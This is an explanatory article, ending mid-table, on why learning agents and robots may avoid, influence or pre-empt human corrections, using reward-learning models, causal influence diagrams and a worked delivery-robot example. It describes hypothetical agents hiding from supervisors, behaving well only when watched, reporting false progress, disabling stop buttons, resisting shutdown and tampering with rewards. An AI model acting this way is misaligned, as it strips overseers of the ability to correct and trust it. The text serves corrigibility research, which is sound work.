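# Why learning agents may avoid, suppress or pre-empt human corrections

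## How a correction can serve as evidence about reward

Learning agents are computer programs, some of which control robots, that change how they act as they gain experience. Someone who sees a robot heading for a flight of stairs may press a stop button, take the controls, push the machine aside or tell it to go another way. Each of these acts is a *correction*, a signal to the agent that its behaviour or goal should change. An *intervention* is a correction that stops the agent or takes control from it while it is acting. An *override* is an intervention that replaces the agent's chosen action with another. The *supervisor* is the person who watches the agent and can correct it.

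Many designs treat corrections as evidence about reward. A person who stops a robot presumably disliked what it was about to do, and the robot can use that information for the rest of the task and for later tasks. But the agent's behavior partly determines which corrections it receives. Nobody will stop a robot on a route that nobody watches, and a robot that works quickly may finish before anyone can stop it. Whether such behavior improves the agent's score depends on how its designers have it use corrections.

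### States, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves through trial and feedback. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, described in enough detail to predict the results of its actions. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the positions and velocities of its joints. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in every state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the goal of training or planning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

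Somebody has to supply an agent's reward function and can easily get it wrong. The *intended* reward function expresses what people want, and the *implemented* reward function is the one the agent currently has. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The arm rates each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the path's length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's angle. The person sitting nearby has certain weights in mind, but the arm starts with different ones and may tilt the cup. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a reward function an expert has written out in full as merely evidence about the intended one, because the expert can vouch for it only in the settings where it has been tried.

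### Stops, takeovers, pushes and instructions

Stopping a robot is the most minimal kind of correction, because it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) ran a mobile robot along sidewalks, among parked bicycles, dense foliage and sun glare, while a human monitor switched off its autonomy whenever it made an undesirable manoeuvre. The robot learned to predict which actions lead to disengagements, and at test time it planned its actions to avoid disengagements. It navigated better than the imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning systems used for comparison.

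When supervisors take control of a robot, they show it what to do instead as well as objecting to what it was doing. *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) describes a walking robot whose supervisors took over when it came too close to people, got into danger, or left the sidewalk and did not recover. Over 3.2 kilometres, the robot avoided 17 of 19 obstacles. It hit a trash bin and a narrow pole, but the supervisors did not take over because both collisions were minor. A record of the takeovers would therefore understate the robot's mistakes.

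A person can correct a robot by pushing it or by changing its instructions. In the study by Losey and colleagues, the person presses the robot arm down when it carries the coffee too high above the table. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a household robot that is told "Avoid the rug." Words need more interpretation than a push. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still for ever, but a person who wanted that would have said so. A sensible reading therefore takes account of what the speaker could have said instead.

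### A noisily rational supervisor

To learn from a correction, an agent needs a *likelihood model*, which is an assumption about how probable that correction would be under each possible intended reward function. The usual model describes a noisily rational person, who corrects more often the worse the agent's behaviour is by the person's own standards, but sometimes lets bad behaviour pass or stops an agent that was doing well.

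Jeon and colleagues put this in a general form by treating each correction as a choice from a set of options. The set is often implicit. A person who presses a stop button could have done nothing, so the options are "press" and "do nothing". The designer then matches each option to a robot trajectory, because reward functions rate trajectories and have no direct rating for button presses. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was going to follow. Pressing the button corresponds to the trajectory up to that moment, with the robot then standing where it is for the remaining time. The probability that the person picks option c is

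P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is a candidate for the intended reward function, and the "grounding function" ψ matches options to trajectories, so r(ψ(c)) is the reward of what the robot will do if the person picks c. The function exp makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them. The denominator sums over all available options c′, so the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person chooses the best option approaches one.

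With two options the formula shrinks. Let d be the reward of stopping minus the reward of going on. Then

P(stop | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

If β is 1 and stopping is better than continuing by 2, the person stops the robot with probability 0.88. If stopping and continuing are equally good, the probability is 0.5, and if continuing is better by 2, it is 0.12.

The formula above, generally known as the Boltzmann formula, was in use before it was applied to robots. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It remains the standard model of human choice in training language models from human preferences, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and designers there usually treat β as a fixed number. Jeon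 and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution that adds no other assumptions.

The agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward function after a correction. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed correction under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a robot is about to cross a rug that its owner may or may not care about. Stopping is better by 2 if the owner cares, and crossing is better by 2 otherwise. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and β is 1, one press of the stop button raises the probability that the owner cares to 0.88. A second press on a similar occasion raises it to 0.98, provided that the two presses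 are independent given the reward function.

A stop can provide more detail than a yes or no. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), the person sees the robot's planned path in advance and chooses when it should end. The options are the possible stopping times, and the probability of stopping at time t grows exponentially with the reward of the path up to t. A stop just before the rug is stronger evidence about the rug than a stop ten steps earlier.

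Intervening also takes effort, which the plain formula leaves out unless a designer adds it to the options' rewards. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of takeovers with an explicit term for it. A person watching a robot arm move fast towards the edge of a countertop is likely to step in if a glass jar stands there, and less likely if the jar is plastic. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on a guess about what the robot will do. In the model,

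P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where both values are by the person's lights, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A high c means that only large errors bring a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised an arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole in a box. The participants were in control for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted none, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. That is one task and a young group of ten, and the model has no place for a supervisor who waits to see whether the robot will recover by itself.

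### From a push to a new set of weights

Pushes show how the inference runs in a working robot, where there is no time for exact Bayesian calculation. Losey and colleagues reduce it to a few steps. The arm feels a force and bends its planned path in that direction, smoothly, with the start and end points held in place. It takes the bent path as the one the person would have preferred. It then compares the two paths feature by feature and shifts its weights by

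new weights = old weights + α · (features of the preferred path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The arm then plans the rest of the task afresh with the new weights. Because the lesson attaches to a feature and not to a spot in space, a push that moves the robot away from one obstacle also moves it away from the next.

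In a first user study, ten people worked with the arm on three tasks, which were keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower, and keeping it away from a laptop. The study compared the learning arm with a standard controller that gives way to a push and then returns to its original path. People pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time, and it came closer to the behaviour they had been told to aim for. When asked whether the robot understood what they wanted, they gave the learning arm an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale and the standard one 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable. Losey and colleagues had set the goal and shown it to the participants, so the study measured how well people can convey a given goal, which is easier to score than how well a robot learns unstated preferences.

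People may also change things by accident when they correct a robot. Someone who presses the arm towards the table may tilt the cup, and a robot that learns from every feature of the push will treat the tilt as intended. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In a second study, with twelve people, this version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and it learned better weights when both the height and the angle of the cup needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed, and the simpler rule did better on height.

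One push may depend on another, which breaks the assumption of independence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had nine people guide two robot arms that carried a full grocery bag between them. A person could move only one arm at a time, so steering the bag towards the right spot meant squeezing or stretching it slightly before bringing the other arm into line. A model that interpreted each push separately inferred from the squeeze that the bag's shape did not matter. It identified the right reward function, out of three, in 31 per cent of cases, slightly below chance. A model that interpreted the whole sequence together did so in 82 per cent.

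### When the likelihood model is wrong

The most common error is to assume that people are more consistent than they are. In the rug example, a hurried owner with a true β of 0.5 who does not care about the rug will still stop the robot 27 per cent of the time. After one such stop, a robot that assumes β = 5 becomes more than 99.99 per cent certain that the rug matters. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β does less damage. If the person never errs, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting candidates whatever finite β the robot assumes, although a low β makes the robot slower to become confident. Their simulations with stops, demonstrations and comparisons support this. Their study with real users had only seven participants and covered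 only demonstrations and comparisons, so the evidence about stops comes from simulated people.

Human errors can also have a pattern that no value of β captures. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to data helped when simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic about how events would turn out. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed a person was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew how the person erred. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward, unaware of a large one further off. The robot infers that the large reward cannot be worth much more. A supervisor with the same failing would stop a robot to avoid a small immediate loss but let it continue towards a large later one, and the robot would interpret both choices as preferences. *The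 Boltzmann Policy Distribution* concludes that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents an alternative model that allows for people who repeatedly make the same errors. The model predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann formula did, but the paper left its use for learning rewards to future work.

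### One stop, several uses

So far, the agent has used the stop as evidence, shifting probability among candidate reward functions while still maximising the expected intended reward. A designer can also use the stop signal in another way.

A push can simply override a robot's action. Losey and colleagues describe most robot arms that work near people as behaving this way. The arm yields to the push, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Its reward function and beliefs don't change, so people who want a different result have to keep pushing.

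Alternatively, a correction can replace the implemented reward function, so that the agent pursues a new goal from then on. The learning robot arm of Losey and colleagues comes close to this in practice. In theory, it holds a probability for every possible set of weights. To react in real time, it keeps only the best estimate, plans as though that estimate were correct, and replaces it after the next push. It also plans as though no further push will come. Losey and colleagues accepted this assumption partly for speed and partly because they did not want a robot that relies on people to move it.

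A designer can also record the stop as a penalty in the agent's score. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe one such method, which gives a negative reward wherever a person intervened and zero everywhere else.

Real systems mix these uses. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-training system that treats a human takeover as a safety override, separate from the agent's own choices, and also stores the person's actions as examples for later training. A takeover can also mean different things in different cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between a supervisor who pulls a robot back from danger and one who shows it how to finish the job, and recommends logging the robot's proposed action separately from the action that took place. It also warns that fewer interventions are not progress if failures increase.

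The agent's incentives depend on how the designer uses a correction. If a stop only gives the agent information, it can help the agent avoid a mistake in pursuing its current goal. If a stop replaces that goal, it can leave the agent worse off by its current goal. If a stop carries a penalty, the penalty counts against the agent even when the supervisor was right to stop it.

### A robot and two corridors

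A small numerical example lets us compare these designs. A delivery robot can reach its destination by a long corridor or a short one. The long corridor is worth 4. The short one is worth 10 if the residents do not mind the robot passing and −10 if they do. The robot assigns probability p to the residents not minding, and p starts at 0.5.

The robot can set out in view of a supervisor or unseen. If it takes the short corridor in view, the supervisor may stop it before it does any harm. The supervisor stops it with probability 0.9 if the residents mind and 0.1 if they do not. A stop reduces the robot's reward by 1, and the robot can still take the long corridor afterwards.

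| | Residents do not mind | Residents mind |
|---|---|---|
| Long corridor from the start | 4 | 4 |
| Short corridor, no stop | 10 | −10 |
| Short corridor, stop, then long corridor | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of a stop on the short corridor, in view | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two stopping probabilities, 0.9 if the residents mind and 0.1 if they do not, fit the Boltzmann formula with β at about 0.22. This assumes that the supervisor compares a robot that stands still, worth 0, with one that goes on, worth −10 if the residents mind and 10 if they do not. A supervisor who looked ahead to the long corridor would value a stop at 3 instead of 0. Stopping would then be better than going on by 13 if the residents mind and worse by 7 if they do not, and no single β would give both probabilities. A β that kept the probability of a needed stop at 0.9 would raise that of a needless stop to about 0.23.

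## What counts as an incentive to avoid, influence or pre-empt a correction

The delivery robot can get stopped less often in several ways. It can take the corridor the residents prefer, set out when nobody is watching, or drive so fast that the supervisor reaches the stop button too late. A log that only counts stops would not distinguish these cases, so we also need to know how an act reduces corrections and why the agent chose it.

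### Three behaviours

An agent *avoids* a correction when it moves to where it cannot be corrected. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the implemented reward function at first favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects this error, so an agent that stays away from that square can keep collecting rocks.

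An agent *influences* a correction when it changes whether, when or how the supervisor corrects it. It may suppress corrections, for example by driving gently only while the supervisor watches or by reporting progress it has not made. It may also provoke corrections. Suppose a robot arm's score rises when the job gets done, and a person who takes over usually does the hardest part. The arm can then raise its score by fumbling until the person steps in.

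An agent *pre-empts* a correction when it makes the correction pointless. It can finish before the supervisor reacts, produce a result that nobody can reverse, or disable the means of correction, for instance by cutting the wire to the stop button. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an extreme form in which people formally keep the power to override a system but can never use it. Clark points out that a system can cause this without harming anyone, so a goal of protecting human welfare does not rule it out.

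Avoiding a correction removes the supervisor's opportunity to correct, influencing it changes what the supervisor decides, and pre-empting it removes the effect of that decision. These behaviours overlap, because a robot that hides also changes whether its supervisor corrects it.

The innocent way to receive fewer corrections is to do the task as people want. The supervisor can still watch, decide and act, but has nothing to correct. Clark lists compliance as one of four options for an agent that stands to lose from an override, along with removing the people who hold the power to override it, becoming indispensable to them and influencing them. On Clark's account, the agent chooses by comparing how burdensome the options are. An agent that gains from fewer corrections may therefore behave well for as long as good behaviour is the least burdensome way to get them.

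### A test for the reason behind an act

To help separate the innocent cases from the others, we can ask whether the agent would still choose the act if the supervisor's response had no effect on its score. If so, the agent has enough reason for the act without considering corrections. Otherwise, the agent benefits from the act because of something the supervisor does or fails to do.

Suppose the delivery robot is certain that the residents do not mind. The short corridor is then worth 10 if the robot sets out unseen. If it sets out in view, the supervisor still stops it with probability 0.1, and a stop leaves it with 3. The expected score in view is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, so the robot goes unseen. If stops had no effect on the score, both options would be worth 10 and the robot would have no reason to hide. Now suppose that setting out unseen also saves time worth 1. The robot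 would then go unseen even if stops had no effect, scoring 11 rather than 10, and escaping the supervisor would be a side effect of saving time. The supervisor would still lose sight of the robot, so an act that passes the test can still do damage.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formalizes a closely related test. Under its first definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different act would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. One example is a robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched the coffee. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it could do just as well without resisting, so it resists in order to stay on. Another example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway,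 so he did not intend to destroy it.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a robot waits near the kitchen because its supervisor will send it there at noon whatever it does. It would not wait there if the instruction had no effect on its score, so it fails the simpler test. But waiting does not change whether, when or how the instruction comes, or what the instruction achieves. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the better answer here, that the robot does not intend the instruction, because the instruction would come whatever the robot did. The simpler test must therefore also require that the act changes the correction or its effect.

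Three further cases show how the test works in practice.

A robot may slow down near people because its reward function includes their safety, in which case it would slow down even if nobody could stop it. If the reward function only penalizes being stopped, the robot slows down because driving fast near people gets it stopped. Its designers may be content with that, but the robot then has no reason to slow down where nobody is watching. The robot may also have both reasons, with neither strong enough alone to make it slow down. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice.

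Suppose a simulated spacecraft loses points only when its supervisor intervenes, and the supervisor intervenes only when a descent goes wrong. The spacecraft can avoid losing points by hovering forever. If interventions didn't affect the score, landing would score as well as hovering, and the spacecraft would have no reason to hover. It therefore hovers to avoid correction. Hovering would not count as avoiding correction if crashes also lost points and landings earned none, because the spacecraft would then have a reason to hover even without a supervisor.

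**An agent that constantly asks permission** would stop asking if the answers had no effect on its score, so the test flags it. It may ask because the answers help it choose better actions, or because it earns points for every "yes". In the second case, it gains by wording its questions so that "yes" is the easy reply. To tell the two cases apart, we have to trace how the answers affect the score.

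### How a causal influence diagram works

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards that shows such routes. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used a causal version to work out what an artificial agent could benefit from observing or controlling. The current definitions come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which supersedes the earlier paper according to the Causal Incentives Working Group, the research group behind much of this work. The method is still used, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

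A designer drawing a diagram starts with the nodes. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for a reward it maximises (called a utility in the literature), and a circle for anything else that may vary. For the delivery robot, the square is its choice of route, including whether it sets out in view. One circle is the residents' attitude, another is whether a stop occurs, and the diamond is the reward. This version needs no second decision because the robot always takes the long corridor after a stop.

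A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing may causally influence another. Route and attitude have arrows into the stop, because the supervisor stops the robot only when it is in view, and does so more often if the residents mind. Route, attitude and stop have arrows into the reward. The arrows must not form a loop.

A dotted arrow into a decision is an *information link*. It shows what the agent knows when it decides. For example, the designer draws a dotted arrow from the residents' attitude to a robot's choice of route only if the robot already knows whether they mind.

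The diagram gives only the structure. A full model also includes the probabilities and rewards, such as the 0.1 chance of a needless stop. Designers can answer some questions about incentives from the structure alone, which is useful because they often know what can affect what long before they know by how much.

### Two rules for reading a diagram

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The first graphical rule follows from these two conditions, and it is that a variable can be worth influencing only if it lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) from a decision to a reward.

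For the delivery robot, the stop lies on such a path (route → stop → reward). The residents' attitude does not, because no arrow runs to it from the route, although the robot would score more if the residents minded less. *Agent Incentives* describes such a variable as having *value of control*, meaning that the agent would gain if it could set the variable at will. The older framework counted value of control as an incentive, with odd results. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, note that a chess program would then always have an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it could not bring that about. Clark similarly uses "incentive" when an agent has a worthwhile way to reduce human overrides and "regret" when it has none.

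The current term for a variable that is both useful to influence and within the agent's reach is an *instrumental control incentive*, or *control incentive* for short. There is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward and E its expected value. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows the decision the agent made. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in all other ways. If the first copy affects the reward, there is a control incentive on X.

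The robot that is certain of the residents' approval does best by setting out unseen, for an expected reward of 10. If it still set out unseen but stops occurred as often as they would in view, its expected reward would fall to 9.3, so there is a control incentive on the stop. This definition is broader than the test for the reason behind an act. When going unseen saves time worth 1, the robot would go unseen even if stops had no effect. But a 0.1 chance of being stopped and ending up with 3 would still lower its expected reward from 11 to 10.2, so the control incentive remains.

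Everitt and colleagues prove the first rule for diagrams with one decision. If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X does not affect the reward. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

Designers can use the rule to find unintended paths to the reward. In the gridworld, the agent's action affects the reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, but also through the implemented reward function, because the agent can step on squares that change that function's settings. The optimal policy for a standard reinforcement-learning agent is to change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collect both. *Agent Incentives* shows how a designer can remove such a path. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks can gain by changing users'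 opinions. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, changing opinions no longer affects its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, generalises the idea to any "delicate" part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end.

Under the second rule, if every path from a variable to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative about something else. Suppose the supervisor has no stop button and can only call out to the robot, which then decides again whether to turn back. If calls do not directly affect the reward, the only path from a call to the reward runs through that second decision. The robot would gain nothing by silencing the supervisor, because it can ignore a useless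 call and would do worse without a useful one.

This distinguishes the two agents that ask permission. If the answers matter only because the agent uses them to choose its next action, it gains nothing from a misleading "yes". If each "yes" also earns a point, there is a second, direct path from the answer to the reward, so the agent can gain from a "yes" whether or not it is true. A stop button also creates a direct path if pressing it halts the robot, delays it or reduces its score.

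The second rule still permits unpleasant behaviour. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. An agent may also have no reason to avoid corrections because it ignores them. For example, a robot that is certain about the residents will keep driving however many calls it receives. Designers therefore also want a *response incentive*, which in *Agent Incentives* means that every optimal policy would react to a change in some variable. Ideally, a safe agent would have a response incentive on its shutdown button but no control incentive on it.

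### What a diagram cannot establish

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If cameras cover every part of the building, the robot's route may make no difference to whether the supervisor stops it, even though the diagram has an arrow from route to stop. *Agent Incentives* proves that, for any diagram with a path from the decision through a variable to the reward, some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce a control incentive, but whether a given robot has one depends on its actual probabilities and rewards. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, so it cannot establish whether hiding is worth a detour.

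A proof that an agent has no such incentive is reliable only if the causal diagram is accurate. A designer who believes that the supervisor sees everything may leave out the arrow from route to stop, and the first rule will then wrongly imply that the robot has no incentive to hide. Some missing arrows are harder to notice. The reward-tampering paper mentions an agent that might change its own reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. A diagram that treats the reward function as private to the agent has no arrow for this effect. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

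The proofs in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision, but most agents make many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss two ways to handle this. The first is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then the analysis no longer shows which of the agent's choices an incentive belongs to. The second is to analyse one decision and hold the others fixed, which they suggest is safe only if nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study. That condition often fails for corrections, because a supervisor who sees fewer mistakes may start to watch less closely.

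They also describe a case in which the one-decision rule misleads. In an actor–critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions to earn a high score from another (the critic), which learns to predict the real reward. The actor's objective is the critic's score, and no path runs from its action through the state of the world to that score. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic adapts to what actually happens. Similar caution applies to a robot that plans using a learned predictor of stops, such as the sidewalk robot of Kahn and colleagues, because its score depends on predicted stops but the predictor learns from real ones.

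For agents that make several decisions, progress has mainly been on the value of information. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete graphical rule for identifying which variables such an agent could benefit from observing. Their rule assumes "sufficient recall", meaning the agent can always choose its next step optimally without knowing which decision rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations meets this condition. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) studies cases that don't meet it. Neither paper gives a matching rule for control incentives. The Working Group's list of papers also includes extensions to games between several agents, imperfect recall and definitions of human control.

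### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

In a given environment, an objective gives an agent an incentive to influence a variable if doing so would raise the agent's expected score, whether or not the agent has discovered this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three stages. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. A robot that has never hidden from its supervisor may have no incentive to hide, may have been trained by a method that keeps the incentive from being revealed, or may have too little experience to have discovered that hiding would raise its score.

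Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a learner can come to act on a hidden incentive. In one experiment, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both zero on average. The intended solution was to predict zero for each. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training, which adjusted the program to reduce its current error, led to the intended solution. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of error was unchanged, many learners now predicted above 0.5, which increased their current error but made the next round easier. Population-based training could select for these later benefits, which ordinary training did not take into account.

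In a second experiment, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. The agent was meant to maximize only its current reward, and so to defect every time. Yet some learning methods led it to cooperate, and sometimes even Q-learning did, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Krueger and colleagues countered the effect in both experiments by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could collect the later benefits of its own actions. This did not work well in their simulation of a content recommender. These are small artificial settings, chosen so that a learner would easily find any incentive open to it, and none of them includes a supervisor. But they show that changing the training method can change which incentives an agent acts on while its objective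 stays the same.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour also does not rule that behaviour out. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. Similarly, a robot with no incentive to escape its supervisor may drive out of sight because the shortest route leads there.

Ward and colleagues look for intentions in an agent's behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin that is normally at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained only on the normal layout, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. To test a robot in the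 same way, an experimenter would guarantee that it won't be stopped and check whether it still takes the hidden route.

The method identifies the agent's actual reasons only if the agent would choose optimally after every such change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues also report a misleading result with the language model GPT-4. The model translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to give the user that knowledge, but the added sentence may just have made the request look more dangerous. A robot test could go wrong in a similar way if the experimenter sent the supervisor out of the room to guarantee that no stop would come, because the robot might react to the empty room rather than to the guarantee.

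## The ideal Bayesian learner and the case for welcoming correction

A *Bayesian learner* maximises the expected intended reward and uses corrections only to update its beliefs about that reward. Such an agent seems to have no reason to avoid correction. It is trying to get people what they want without knowing exactly what that is, and a correction gives it evidence. Free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, so the agent does at least as well by allowing the correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that could disable its own off switch.

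The conclusion depends on the correction being free, and on the agent understanding its supervisor well enough to learn from it.

### Why free evidence never hurts

The claim about evidence is a theorem of decision theory, usually credited to a note I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

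Suppose an agent has to pick one action a from a fixed set. It can pick now, or it can first make an observation, whose possible results are e, and then pick. Write U(a) for the value of an action and E for an expected value. Good proved that

Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The right side is the value of committing to one action for all cases, and the left side is the average value of picking the best action for each result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, summarises the proof by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax. Such a government will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by applying a single regime everywhere.

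The evidence does not have to be reliable. Ahmed and Salow's example is a bettor who can listen to a free tip before deciding whether to back a horse. The tipster may often be wrong, but the bettor has some opinion about how often, and can ignore a tip that isn't good enough to act on. The tip may still mislead the bettor, but the theorem only concerns what the bettor should expect beforehand. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that are unsure what they have observed, which would cover a robot that only partly hears its supervisor.

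### Direct learning and its three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a causal influence diagram. They call a design *direct learning* when the agent's reward depends on the intended reward function itself. No action can change that function, and corrections enter the diagram only as data about it. One such design is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows.

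Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, a direct learner can gain from influencing corrections only by making them more informative about the intended reward function.

First, a correction must not directly affect the world. A stop button that halts the robot breaks this condition. Second, corrections must carry no information about how the world works. Suppose a supervisor knows which floors are slippery and calls out when the robot approaches one. The robot could then gain by heading towards a doubtful patch just to hear whether the supervisor calls. Third, the reward must not depend on the corrections themselves, as it would if the robot lost a point for each one.

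If corrections neither affect the world directly nor count in the reward, they can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent then has nothing to gain except better information, as with the supervisor who can only call out. If corrections also reveal nothing about how the world works, they can only be informative about the intended reward function.

In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user has no reason to avoid the user's square, so it goes there as soon as possible, learns that people want diamonds, and collects them. If the board also contained an untrustworthy source of instructions, the direct learner would not change its beliefs based on those instructions.

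### The corridor robot

The delivery robot from the earlier example is a Bayesian learner, but its supervisor has a stop button, and each stop lowers the robot's reward by 1. Corrections therefore affect the world directly.

The robot assigns probability p to the residents not minding. If they do not mind, the short corridor in view of the supervisor is worth 9.3, as before. If they do mind, it is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. The expected reward in view is therefore

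9.3p + 1.7(1 − p) = 1.7 + 7.6p

When no one sees the robot, it can choose between the long corridor, worth 4, and the short one, which has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

At p = 0.5, the short corridor is worth 5.5 if the supervisor can see the robot and 0 if not, and the long corridor is worth 4. The robot therefore does best by taking the short corridor in view of the supervisor, who can stop it. The same holds for every p between about 0.30 and 0.94. Below 0.30, the robot takes the long corridor, where it makes no difference whether the supervisor is watching.

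Supervision also makes the robot more willing to take risks. At p = 0.35, the robot believes that the residents probably mind, so without a supervisor it would take the long corridor. Under supervision it tries the short one, which is worth 4.36. It accepts a 6.5 per cent chance of disturbing residents who mind because the supervisor will usually stop it in time.

At p = 0.95, the robot prefers to go unseen because its expected reward is 9.0 unseen and 8.92 in view. In view, it expects a stop with probability 0.14. Stops lower its expected reward by 0.14, while what it learns from them raises it by only 0.06.

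We can find the cause by changing the rules about stops. In the table, a stop carries either a penalty of 1 or no penalty, and it either forces the robot to take the long corridor or leaves it free to continue along the short one.

| Expected reward | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route unseen | 4.00 | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| Short corridor in view, a stop costs 1 and binds | 5.50 | 8.92 | 9.22 |
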